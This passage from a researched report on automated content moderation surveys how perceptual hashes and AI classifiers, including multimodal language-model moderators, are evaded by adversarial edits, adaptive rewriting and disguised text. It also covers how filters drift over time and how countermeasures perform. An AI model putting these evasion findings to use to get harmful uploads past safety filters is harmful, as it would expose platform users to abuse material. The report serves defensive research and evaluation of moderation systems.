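| 90 | About 1.6 billion | 36% |

They also assumed that one picture in 10,000 was illegal, which is 450,000 a day. Even if the system caught all of those at the lowest threshold, fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

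A threshold of 70 is about 27% of the bits. If false matches grow in proportion to the list, the same threshold with 47.2 million entries would flag roughly 10% of innocent pictures, which no platform could tolerate. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers used a partly automated procedure to remove duplicates from their test images, and any duplicates they missed would count as false matches. Still, a platform with a very long list would probably need a threshold well below 30%, and the second study found much higher evasion rates at such thresholds.

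Uploaders can also evade matching without a search. Madden and colleagues applied four ordinary kinds of edit to 1,000 images. Two caused no misses at the 30% distance, but the other two caused misses in 44% to 100% of cases, depending on the hash. Their conclusion about robustness covers only the calculated changes. Ordinary edits may matter more in practice, since many people whose copies of the Christchurch video got past Facebook had altered them by accident.

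Tests of the opposite trick, making an innocent file match a forbidden one, conflict for similar reasons. Madden and colleagues never got a picture's hash to within 10% of a chosen target. They cite earlier work with success rates of 83% for PhotoDNA and 100% for PDQ, but that work allowed at least 600,000 queries, more visible changes and hashes up to 30% away from the target. Madden and colleagues' stricter limit on visible change seems reasonable, since the trick works only if the file looks innocent.

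### Remedies that platforms might try first

Jain and colleagues considered several simple remedies. Raising the threshold catches more altered copies but soon produces too many false matches to manage. Adding altered copies to the list helps only if the next copy resembles one already there. When the researchers made 50 altered copies of each of 100 images, the hashes of an image's copies differed from one another by about the match threshold.

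A platform could also wait until an account has several matches before acting. In a simple model, each user sent 1,000 images, and offenders sent 100 illegal ones, all altered. Offenders and innocent users were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches. An offender who forgot to alter some files would stand out much more, so waiting for several matches may work better against careless offenders than the model implies.

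Longer hashes might separate different pictures better and so allow a higher threshold. The researchers left this open, partly because a longer hash reveals more about the picture, which matters to people whose intimate pictures have been hashed for a database. The evidence on that risk is mixed. Madden and colleagues could not recover anything meaningful from the hashes of varied photographs, or identify faces from the hashes of portraits, but Kazempourradi and colleagues cite work that reconstructed recognisable images from all three hashes.

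### Adding random noise

Someone probing a hash learns from the small differences between one result and the next. Madden and colleagues proposed flipping some of the bits at random to hide those differences. Flipping 10% of the bits lowered the highest evasion rate at the 30% distance from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash.

At a distance of 20%, attacks still evaded PhotoDNA at least 95% of the time. Flipping 20% or 30% of the bits gave the same results for PhotoDNA as flipping 10%, which is odd if the noise provides the protection. Lowd and Meek had also warned, about spam filters, that an adversary can repeat a query and average the answers.

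Noise affects honest comparisons too. If a share *a* of a copy's bits differ from the listed hash and the platform flips a share *q* at random, the expected difference becomes

*a* + *q* − 2*aq*.

With *q* = 10%, an exact copy differs by 10% on average, and a copy that would otherwise differ by 5% differs by 14%. A platform would have to raise its threshold to keep catching such copies, and Madden and colleagues did not measure how many more false matches that would cause.

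### Guarantees and learned hashes

Another approach is adversarial training, which trains a learned hash on images altered to fool it. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) used it to produce a 96-bit hash called DINOHash. In a later test, an evader who knew how the system worked got past it every time, and one without that knowledge (a black-box setting) did so 15.6% of the time.

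Tests like these can show only that a hash resists the attacks researchers have tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size, however it is made, can turn a match into a miss. CertPHash, a 2025 method, trains a new hash that comes with such a proof, so a platform would have to replace its current hash to use it.

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, published in August, describe DualShield, which strengthens existing learned hashes without retraining them. It has two parts:

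- Smoothing compares many slightly noisy versions of the upload and the listed picture, then takes the majority verdict.
- Hardening slightly alters a picture before the platform first publishes it, so that later copies are harder to push past the threshold.

Smoothing provides the guarantee. If the added noise has standard deviation *σ*, and the noisy versions match with probability at least *p*, the verdict cannot change as long as the total change to the upload is smaller than

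*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, if *σ* is 0.1 and *p* is 99.87%, then *R* is about 0.3. Because the platform estimates *p* from a sample, the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence.

The researchers tested DualShield on eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash, and counted an evasion only if the picture had matched before the attack. Their results are averages over the eight hashes and three sizes of attack.

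| Version | Evasion with full knowledge of the system | Black-box evasion | Certified radius *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hashes | 98.6% | 20.6% | None for six of the eight |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

The certified radius is tiny: even the smallest attacks in the test could change a picture by more than 130 times as much, and a screenshot or a sticker is far outside the guarantee. The system also resists some larger changes, but this protection has been measured, not proved. Attackers with full knowledge of the system evaded it 0.09% of the time with the smallest attacks and 30.8% of the time with the largest, which also damaged the pictures more.

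Most of the gain against black-box attacks comes from hardening, which is more difficult to use in moderation than smoothing. A platform can harden a picture that it publishes, but not an abuse image that was already circulating elsewhere when a hotline listed it. For that material, only the figures for smoothing alone apply. Hardening is also meant to be imperceptible, but with some hashes it visibly changed the image's texture.

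DualShield makes the hashes worse at recognising copies with ordinary edits. One hash's miss rate on these copies rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, and the average across all eight hashes rose from about 0.25% to 6%. On those averages, DualShield reduces the total number of misses only if black-box attacks account for more than about 23% of altered copies. If the evaders have full knowledge of the system, the threshold falls to about 6%. Platforms rarely know what share of altered copies are attacks.

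The tests also don't establish that the rate of false matches is low enough. Most of the hashes had a collision rate of 0.0% on unrelated pairs, but a rate of one in 10,000 would also round to 0.0% and would be far too high for a long list of known files. One of the two CertPHash versions matched 100% of unrelated pairs in this setup, with or without DualShield, which makes it useless as a filter even though a hash that matches everything is very hard to evade.

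### Where the law requires matching

In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, and the regulator Ofcom recommends measures for doing so in codes of practice. The first codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice* says the measures "are not mandatory in themselves". A company that follows all the relevant measures automatically counts as compliant, but it may use others if it can show that they comply equally well.

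Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published in May, added hash matching for intimate images that people share without consent. The UK government's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* apply this measure to services where users share images or video, if they fall into one of these groups:

- services at high risk of this abuse that mainly carry pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK;
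- large services at medium or high risk.

Ofcom suggests using a hash database such as StopNCII and expected the measure to take effect in autumn 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to prepare.

Further measures went to Parliament on 16 November. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), pornography sites will have to use hash matching to find child sexual abuse material, and other platforms will have to use it against terrorist content.

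The European Union allows messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material but does not require them to. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that the earlier permission expired after 3 April 2026, members having voted 311 to 228 against the proposed extension. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows that governments finished adopting a replacement on 23 July. The replacement lasts until 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The EU rules therefore don't cover the kind of scanning that Jain and colleagues considered not ready for use.

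### Material that is not on any list

Matching finds only copies of listed files, however good the hash is. If 60% of the forbidden pictures uploaded to a platform are copies of listed ones, and matching detects 95% of those copies, it catches 57% of the forbidden pictures. A perfect hash would raise that to only 60%.

Matching always misses the first copy of any picture or video, as it did with the live broadcast from Christchurch. It also misses newly generated AI material until someone finds it and adds its hash to a list. The British measures announced in November reflect this limit. The Internet Watch Foundation, which helps compile such lists, welcomed both the wider use of hash matching and a separate responsibility on services to stop the spread of abuse material that is not yet known.

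## Studies of how filters lose accuracy over time

A classifier can flag material that isn't on any list, but its training examples end on a particular date. After that, people discuss new events, words change meaning, platforms rewrite their rules and uploaders adapt. Researchers have measured the resulting loss of accuracy mainly for hate speech and abuse in text. The results range from almost no loss to missing more than half of the abusive posts the classifier would otherwise have caught.

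### Splitting the data by date

Researchers usually train a classifier on a random part of a labelled dataset and test it on the rest. Both parts cover the same months, so most of the topics and slang in the test also appear in the training data. A platform's filter, however, classifies posts written after its training data. To imitate this, researchers sort the posts by date, train on the earlier ones and test on the later ones. The difference between the two results estimates how far the usual test overstates accuracy on future posts.

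The 2026 review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* lists training on data newer than the test data as one of two biases that invalidate a large fraction of published detection results. It adds that researchers can't detect drift with a dataset collected at a single moment, however they split it.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compares random and chronological splits of five datasets, with the same share of abusive posts in the training and test data. The table gives F1 scores for language models fine-tuned on each dataset.

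| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | 0.169 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.008 |
| Chinese Weibo comments, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.007 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.005 |

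Longer periods generally meant larger losses, but the Chinese dataset covers eight years and shows almost no loss. Jin and colleagues think how each team collected its data may explain this. The Chinese team searched for general terms such as "feminism". The team behind the first English dataset also searched for an Australian cooking show, and abuse of its contestants dominated the later abusive tweets. A classifier trained on the earlier tweets had hardly seen the contestants' names.

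On that English dataset, the score of a model that other researchers had already trained on 11 hate and toxicity datasets fell by 0.129 instead of 0.169. Even so, the share of abusive tweets it caught fell from 84% to 40%. Its precision on abusive tweets rose slightly, so the older training data led to missed abuse rather than more false alarms.

The two splits use different test tweets, so the later tweets might have been harder to classify. That is less likely because a general language model given only an instruction, with no training on the dataset, scored 0.07 higher on the later tweets than on the random selection. Jin and colleagues suspect that the later tweets were easier for it because they contained more swearing.

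Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, avoided the problem by testing two classifiers on the same comments. They used 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, and took the test comments from the last eight months. One classifier was trained on comments from before that period, and the other on the same number of comments from across all 20 months.

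The outdated classifier had an F1 score of 0.590 and the more current one 0.632. The gap between them grew from 0.04 in the first test month to 0.10 in the last. Both classifiers got worse, and the growing gap accounts for only about 0.06 of the 0.18 fall in the outdated classifier's score. The age of its training data may explain more than 0.06 of the fall, because two thirds of the more current classifier's training data was also from before the test period. But the later comments may have been harder to judge for other reasons.

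The researchers also divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. Classifiers lost up to 0.31 when tested on later blocks but little or nothing when tested on earlier ones. Justen and colleagues suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, so recent comments still contain many of the older topics.

### Scores that fall because the mix of posts changes

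When hateful posts become rarer, a filter's precision falls, so its F1 score for those posts can drop even if its error rates stay the same. This affects *Time of Your Hate*, an early and often-cited study by Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020). They trained a language model on 11,009 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, most of them selected with search terms about migrants, Muslims and Roma, and tested it on about 2,000 tweets a month from September 2018 to February 2019. The model's F1 score for hateful tweets fell from 0.557 in the first month to 0.330 in the last.

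Over the same months, the share of hateful tweets in the samples fell from 32.5% to 8.6%. In September, the model caught 53.5% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 17% of the others. With the same error rates, its F1 score in February would have been about 0.32, so the smaller share of hateful tweets can account for the entire fall in F1. The model caught a larger share of hateful tweets in February, 70.7%, but it also flagged more harmless ones.

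A comparison within a single month is better evidence of ageing. On the February tweets, the model trained on the old data had an F1 score of 0.587, averaged over hateful and other tweets. The same model trained on 9,991 tweets from the preceding five months scored 0.679. The newer training set was slightly smaller, so size can't explain the improvement. But part of the difference may come from tweet length, because Twitter's data service had cut the older tweets off at 140 characters and supplied the newer ones in full.

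*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to 20 models, including general language models, using English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

Again, the mix of posts changed. One small model in the study never correctly flagged a hateful post, and its scores imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample to 29%. GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from roughly 30% to 36%. The changing mix therefore explains about four fifths of the fall in GPT-4o's scores, and extra false alarms explain the rest.

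GPT-4o's training data also runs up to October 2023, and all of these posts are older than that, so the result doesn't show how well a language model handles posts newer than its training data.

The study also compared the models' rankings over time with their rankings on four fixed benchmarks, including HateCheck. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.15, but all their 90% confidence intervals included zero. Good benchmark results therefore didn't predict good results over time, although 20 models are too few to establish that the relationship is negative.

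### Four causes of decline

The pandemic is the clearest measured example of a new topic reducing a filter's accuracy. In the newspaper comments that Justen and colleagues tested, the word "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in the next two months. Between January and March, the outdated classifier's F1 score fell from 0.64 to 0.53. The score of the classifier trained on some data from that period fell only from 0.65 to 0.64.

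Changed meanings are harder to measure because the old meaning usually survives. "Snowflake" became a political insult, but people still use it to talk about the weather. In *HALTT* (2026), Franzese, Benamara and colleagues screened more than 20,000 candidates and kept 19 words that had shifted this way. Their lexicon lists each word's ordinary and derogatory senses. Other researchers could use it to build a test, but Franzese and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy filters lose.

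*Hatevolution* tested GPT-4o and Perspective on 341 pairs of sentences in which a new expression replaced an older one without changing the sentence's meaning. GPT-4o classified the two sentences differently in 9.4% of pairs, and Perspective did so in 2.9%. The new expressions included both newly invented words and old words with new meanings, so the figures don't isolate the effect of words changing meaning.

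When a platform changes its rules, the correct verdict on the same post can change immediately. Few studies measure this effect directly, but comparing two sets of rules in use at the same time gives some idea of it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares OpenAI's text classifier with Jigsaw's Perspective by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On hateful text labelled under OpenAI's rules, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. On threats labelled under Jigsaw's rules, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.61 and Perspective 0.75. The two companies' categories match only roughly, and the classifiers' training data also differed, so the rules explain only part of these gaps.

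A filter's behaviour can also change even if its written rules don't. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly tests language models on social and political topics. The models' behaviour changed over time in undocumented ways, and the changes differed between models. The researchers could not tell whether the changes came from new policies, other updates or randomness in the models' answers. A platform that rents such a model would have to keep testing it on a fixed set of posts to notice such changes.

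The effect of uploaders' adaptation is easiest to isolate in the laboratory. In *EvoHarmBench*, twelve rounds of rewriting roughly doubled the share of posts that got past the leading models. The underlying messages and the moderators' instructions stayed the same, so new topics or rules can't explain the increase. However, nobody knows how many weeks or months of real adaptation the twelve rounds represent.

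### Telling evasion from ordinary change

A graph of accuracy over time can't show whether a filter is getting worse because topics have changed or because uploaders have learned to evade it. Suppose a filter catches 80% of violations in January and 60% in June. The drop could occur because a quarter of the June violations concerned a new event and the filter missed all of them, or because a quarter of uploaders had learned a disguise that always worked. The platform could address the first problem by training the filter on examples of the new topic, but the second may return in another form as soon as the platform retrains the filter.

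Researchers could better estimate how moderation affects a filter's accuracy by comparing a moderated space with a similar unmoderated one. They would run the same unchanged filter on posts from both and have people label random samples, including posts that the platform blocked. If the filter's recall fell by 20 percentage points in the moderated space and by 12 in the other, the estimated effect of moderation would be 8 points. This estimate assumes that the two communities would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption fails if banned users move from one to the other, or if people carry coded language between them.

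Chen, Zhang and Wilson found that Weibo users began adopting substitute words within hours of the first censorship of a topic. Vocabulary normally changes much more slowly, so the timing suggests that the censorship prompted the switch. The Instagram studies of spelling variants had no unrestricted community for comparison. A platform could create one by introducing a new rule in some regions before others, provided that users in different regions don't mix much.

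A third option is to test the filter on each post twice, once as written and once after a person has rewritten it in plain words. If the filter catches the plain version but misses the original, the wording caused the miss. If it misses both, it probably doesn't cover the topic or isn't strict enough. The plain meanings that Jian and colleagues collected for *EvoHarmBench* would suit this test, although the test still wouldn't show why the writer chose the wording.

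### From public datasets to real traffic

A filter's training data can differ from the content it screens even when both are recent. Markov and colleagues measured this gap on text that customers sent to OpenAI's language models, which is often much longer than a social media post. They trained classifiers on three mixtures of data and tested them all on this customer text. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve.

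| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| All of these, plus 60,000 labelled production examples | 0.843 | 0.621 |

The production examples helped far more than a similar number of synthetic ones, so the improvement can't come only from having more data. The researchers also used 100,000 unlabelled production texts by training the classifier to represent public and production text in similar ways. When the only labelled data was public, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281, still far below the result with labelled production data.

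One example from the paper shows how such a gap arises. An earlier version of the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. A random test split of the same public data would have contained the same pattern, so relying on the sign could have raised the classifier's test score.

Image classifiers have a similar problem with AI-generated pictures. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used the same search terms to collect real images from a large web dataset and generated ones from an online gallery. Three annotators examined 12,932 images. After unusable ones were removed, 10,146 remained, 4,048 of them unsafe. The team tested five existing safety classifiers and three multimodal models on this set.

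Classifiers trained only on real images did worse on AI-generated ones. The generated images tended to be noisier and more complex, and often showed unsafe content in an artistic style or as a grid of pictures. Most of the classifiers were also easier to fool with small, calculated changes to generated images than to real ones. The researchers then fine-tuned a multimodal model on data that included many generated images, and it outperformed the other classifiers across five outside datasets.

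The two image sources differed in more than how the pictures were made. The annotators discarded 29% of the generated images as unusable, compared with 13% of the real ones, and people who post to an AI art gallery may choose different subjects. The annotators agreed only moderately on the labels (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect), and Alecci and colleagues cite later work that found possibly mislabelled images in the set. Generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so grids and painterly styles may now be less of a problem, but a classifier trained on images from one generation of models may still have trouble with images from the next.

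### What generated material changes

Hash matching can find copies of a generated picture once it is on a list, but it misses new pictures, so an uploader can avoid it by generating a new one each time. In the earlier example, matching caught 57% of forbidden pictures when 60% of them were copies of listed files. If generated pictures reduce that share to 30%, the same system catches only 28.5%, even though it detects copies as well as before.

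Image generators also make it easy to produce many different pictures. The largest spam campaign that Yuan and colleagues found in 2018 used 1,238 altered versions of one picture. A similar campaign today could use 1,238 unrelated pictures with the same message. Platforms would then depend more on classifiers, account checks and whatever the pictures still have in common, such as an advertiser's contact details.

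### Drift alarms and retraining

A platform can look for drift without labelling every post by automatically comparing recent posts with older ones. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested several alarms of this kind on comments from news sites in *DriftGuard*. One compared how often short sequences of letters occurred in older and newer comments, on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (completely different). The result was 0.08, well below the alarm threshold of 0.30. Two other alarms did go off, one because the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the other because toxic comments that the filter missed had risen by 1.2 points as a share of all comments.

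The researchers conclude that a general measure can miss a change in a small but harmful part of the data. That is plausible, but the result depends heavily on the thresholds they chose. Even when they replaced the comments with an entirely different dataset written to fool classifiers, the distance was 0.28, too low to trigger the general alarm. The filter also lost little accuracy on the newer comments. The team had set it to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in the older data, and it caught 84.5% in the newer data.

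The researchers then updated the filter with 800 recent labelled comments. Choosing these at random, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, raised the share of toxic comments caught (recall) from 84.5% to 85.0%. Choosing mainly comments that the filter had likely misclassified, in either direction, or found borderline raised it to 87.8%. The paper also reports that random selection left fewer toxic comments undetected overall, but that figure is incompatible with the recall it gives for the same test set.

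Adding old training data doesn't always improve a filter. When Florio and colleagues trained their model only on tweets from January 2019, it scored 0.673 on the February tweets. Training on all five preceding months raised the score only to 0.679, and adding 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017 lowered it to 0.667. Florio and colleagues suggest using data no more than about six months older than the posts being filtered. Justen and colleagues saw significant losses in performance within four months. These results come from immigration tweets and newspaper comments, so other platforms would have to measure their own rate of decline.

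Labeling time adds to the delay between retraining rounds. If a platform retrains every three months and its labels take a month to arrive, the newest examples behind its filter are always between one and four months old. A coded phrase can spread and disappear in that time. Even recent data may not help much against the next disguise. Jian and colleagues tested three small moderation models with and without extra training on real platform data. After adaptive rewriting, the extra training lowered the evasion rate from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and raised it slightly for the other two.

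### Labels from posts the filter already flagged

Reviewers mostly see posts that a filter has flagged or a user has reported. If the platform retrains the filter on their decisions, the training data will underrepresent the violations that the filter misses.

For example, suppose users post 900 violations of a familiar kind and 100 in a new disguise. The filter flags 90% of the familiar ones and 5% of the disguised ones, so reviewers receive 810 familiar violations and 5 disguised ones. Disguised posts make up 10% of all violations but only 0.6% of the violations in the new training data. The retrained filter may become even better at catching familiar violations, and it would score very well on a test that uses the reviewers' labels.

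User reports correct some of this, but they have their own bias. *EvoHarmBench* started from posts that users had reported, so it leaves out successful disguises that nobody reported. Justen and colleagues had better data because the newspaper's moderators checked every comment before publication and kept the rejected ones. A platform with millions of uploads a day can't check each one this way.

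Markov and colleagues combined three ways of choosing texts for labelling: at random, from those with high scores, and from those with scores close to 0.5. This made rare violations much easier to find. Self-harm content, for example, made up 1.85% of the texts chosen by the combined method, compared with 0.09% of a random sample. But a well-disguised text with a score of 0.02 would be chosen only by random sampling, where reviewers would have to read about 10,000 texts to find nine examples of self-harm content, disguised or not.

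The labels can also drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports that people's judgements of abusive language shift between labelling sessions and depend on their working conditions. Florio and colleagues suspected a similar problem when the share of tweets labelled hateful fell sharply, because their annotators were using guidelines with examples from earlier years. A platform can check for this by mixing old posts into each new batch. If reviewers now judge those posts differently, at least part of the apparent drift comes from the reviewers rather than the uploads.

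## Trials of countermeasures and their costs

The most direct response to a disguise is to train the filter on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with SmuggleBench, their collection of 1,700 images containing harmful text that multimodal models tend to miss. They added 1,700 harmless images from the web, trained a small open model on half of the combined set and tested it on the other half. The evasion rate fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, but the false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 8.2%.

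### Training on disguised examples

Both halves of the data contained the same nine kinds of disguise, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle a new one. Li and colleagues also suspect that the model mainly learned what disguised images look like. After training, it flagged 86.5% of them on average but extracted the harmful text from only 34.9%, so it flagged at least 51.6% without extracting the text. For optical illusions, that share was at least 75.6%.

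Every disguised image in the training set was harmful, so strange lettering was a good clue that an image was harmful. On a real platform, a model using that clue could flag a handwritten birthday card or a poster with decorative type. The 8.2% figure may understate this problem, because the harmless images were a general collection and apparently not chosen to resemble the disguised ones.

Stimberg and colleagues applied the same alterations to pictures of dogs, boats and everything else, so an alteration gave their models no such clue to the correct label. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that platforms should also train filters on harmless posts with the same disguises.

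Training on more disguises had limited benefits. When Stimberg and colleagues added alterations to the training data one at a time, accuracy on three alterations left out of training jumped whenever a new addition resembled one of them, but otherwise hardly changed. A model trained on all 19 of the other alterations did worse on those three than larger models trained on none of the 19. Four methods designed to cope with distribution shift gave no significant improvement, and training on imperceptible changes made models worse at recognising visibly altered pictures.

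Training on ordinary moderation data helped even less in *EvoHarmBench*. Three small models were each trained on 5,000 posts from a real platform, half of them harmful, and they barely improved or got slightly worse. The largest gain was for pornography, where one model's evasion rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%, but the same model did slightly worse on spam, gambling and advertising.

This result looks very different from the fall to 13.5% on SmuggleBench, but the tests differ in two important ways. Li and colleagues trained on disguised examples and tested on a fixed set, while Jian and colleagues trained on general platform data and let the rewriting software adapt to each retrained model. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train a model on disguised examples and then let an opponent adapt to it.

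### Four rounds of attack and retraining

An earlier study, *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), came close to that experiment, with people as the opponents. Over four months, 20 trained annotators wrote English text to fool a hate speech classifier. The researchers first trained it on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets, then retrained it after each round with the new entries added.

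From the second round on, half the entries were small edits that reversed the correct label. An annotator might change the target of an attack from a minority group to the local council. The classifier had to learn from pairs of sentences that shared most of their words but had different labels.

| Round | Entries that fooled the classifier | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
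| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The paper's text gives the last two figures in reverse order for the first and last rounds. This report uses the order in the paper's table, which is the only order that fits the number of entries of each kind in the first round.

After the second round, the overall improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Annotators still got almost a third of their hateful entries past the final version. These results understate the progress, because the annotators were also getting better at getting hateful entries past the filter. On test entries from the fourth round, the final version had an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the version from two rounds earlier.

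Vidgen and colleagues also tested each version of the classifier on HateCheck, a fixed set of messages. Overall accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, but the first retraining made the classifier worse at recognising harmless messages, and it got only 67% of them right. The entries added for that retraining were 65% hateful and included no paired edits. The final version got 93% of the harmless messages right. The paired edits added later may explain much of this recovery, although the later versions also had more data. The HateCheck scores may also overstate how well the classifier works, because the researchers had told second-round annotators to target weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests.

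This kind of training takes a lot of work. The project paid annotators £16 an hour. It also needed experts to check disputed entries and a website that showed annotators the classifier's results immediately. A platform would also have to repeat the process as uploaders changed their methods.

Training on small, calculated changes has been studied more. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, compared nine such training methods with ordinary training, using 240 image models and 13 types of attack. Their tests included attackers whose own models differ from the target in design and training data, as is usually the case when someone attacks a platform. They note that such training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images, takes longer and sometimes fails against other attacks. Their tasks were simple, such as telling cats from dogs, so a platform would have to repeat the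 comparison on its own material before choosing a method.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image models and found that adversarial examples computed from hardened ones were better at fooling other models. A company that published a hardened filter could therefore help people attack other companies' filters. This matters less for uploaders who use visible disguises and don't compute adversarial examples.

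### Step-by-step reasoning

Platforms can change a model's instructions without retraining it. Li and colleagues told the largest Qwen model to examine each image closely and work out any hidden meaning before giving a verdict. The evasion rate fell from 90.4% to 83.2%, but the false positive rate on 1,700 harmless images rose from 1.5% to 4.2%.

With reasoning, the share of images from which the model extracted the text rose only from 31.1% to 32.8%. On optical illusions, the evasion rate stayed at 99.0%. Reasoning can't recover text that the vision encoder has lost, which is consistent with the results of *Humanity's First Exam*, where extra reasoning had little effect on vision questions.

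Some of the gain may come from the model flagging all images more readily. To check, the researchers could have lowered the original model's threshold until it also flagged 4.2% of harmless images, then compared the evasion rates. Better information may help more than longer reasoning. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, giving Gemini a list of harm categories more than doubled the share of harmful videos it caught, without increasing false alarms.

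### Undoing the disguise

Text normalisation converts altered spellings back to standard ones before the text reaches a classifier. Software might replace look-alike letters and delete invisible characters. This takes little computing power and doesn't require retraining the classifier.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested this approach on a Polish classifier for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. With normalisation, altering the text changed two thirds fewer verdicts. Normalisation also raised the classifier's average F1 score across the five categories by 6.9 percentage points on adversarial text. A test like this is partly circular if the altered texts use the same substitutions that the software reverses, and it doesn't show what would happen if uploaders switched to other substitutions.

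How well normalisation works depends on when a platform applies it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which concerns the related task of detecting AI-written text, found that normalising new text was an effective defence. Normalising the training data as well removed the altered examples the classifier could have learned from.

Many disguises use slang or memes rather than altered spelling. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) studied abuse among fans of otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. Of the toxic passages on Weibo, nearly 40% used some kind of disguise, 26.5% used community slang or memes, and only 5.0% used homophones or look-alike characters. The paper proposes separate normalisation steps for each type of disguise but doesn't test them. The step for slang requires someone to compile a dictionary and keep it current. The study found about 320 Chinese and 85 English toxic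 terms that standard word lists lacked.

Normalisation can increase false alarms in two ways. Software that looks for words that sound like known insults will also match innocent words with the same pronunciation. Normalisation can also bring back false alarms that users had learned to avoid. The TikTok creator who lost an educational video because it contained the word "harassment" could use a coded spelling next time, but normalisation would turn it back into "harassment".

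### Combining cheap and expensive models

*Filter-And-Refine* describes TikTok's trial of a cascade, in which a light model decides which videos a multimodal model will check. The light model compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk ones and passes on those that are similar. This cut the traffic to the multimodal model by 97.5%. At about 400 million uploads a day, that would leave it 10 million videos to check.

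TikTok compared the cascade with its existing system on live traffic for 12 kinds of violation. Automatic actions rose by 41% on average, and precision improved by 19%. If both gains are relative to the same earlier system, correct actions rose by about 68%, and wrongful actions fell provided the earlier precision was above about 60%.

These are strong results for ordinary moderation, but they don't show what share of violations the cascade catches. More actions could mean that the cascade catches a larger share or that users posted more violations. The offline test used 50,000 of the videos that the light model had forwarded, so it also leaves out any violations the light model wrongly discarded. The paper acknowledges that the light model can miss violations.

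Disguised videos are particularly likely to be missed because a successful imitation of permitted content may not resemble anything in the bank. Once staff know about a disguise, they can add an example to the bank without retraining, which should help the platform respond quickly. To find unknown disguises, the platform could send a random sample of discarded videos to the larger model. Sampling one in every 1,000 would add about 390,000 videos a day and increase that model's workload by roughly 4%.

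*GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, also found that mid-sized models could handle most routine traffic at much lower cost than leading ones. But a model's average score on routine posts doesn't reliably predict how well it handles disguised ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, a small model designed for speed got almost no credit on vision questions under the strict score.

### Account histories and limits on feedback

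Kaushik and colleagues recommend that Roblox use a slower, more capable model, possibly with human help, to check users whose messages it has already filtered many times. They also suggest sharing information about these users between games, so that someone blocked in one would face stricter checks in the next. With this untested approach, Roblox could analyse whole conversations for a small group of users, which would be too expensive to do for every player.

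A simple count of flagged messages would be a bad way to choose which players get stricter checks, because it would penalise those who send more messages. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, its errors are independent, and stricter checks begin after seven flags. A player who sends 500 harmless messages has a 24% chance of reaching seven, and one who sends 1,000 has an 87% chance. Using the share of messages flagged would be fairer to talkative players. It would still penalise people whose dialect or usual topics lead to more false flags, and stricter checks could then wrongly flag even more of their messages.

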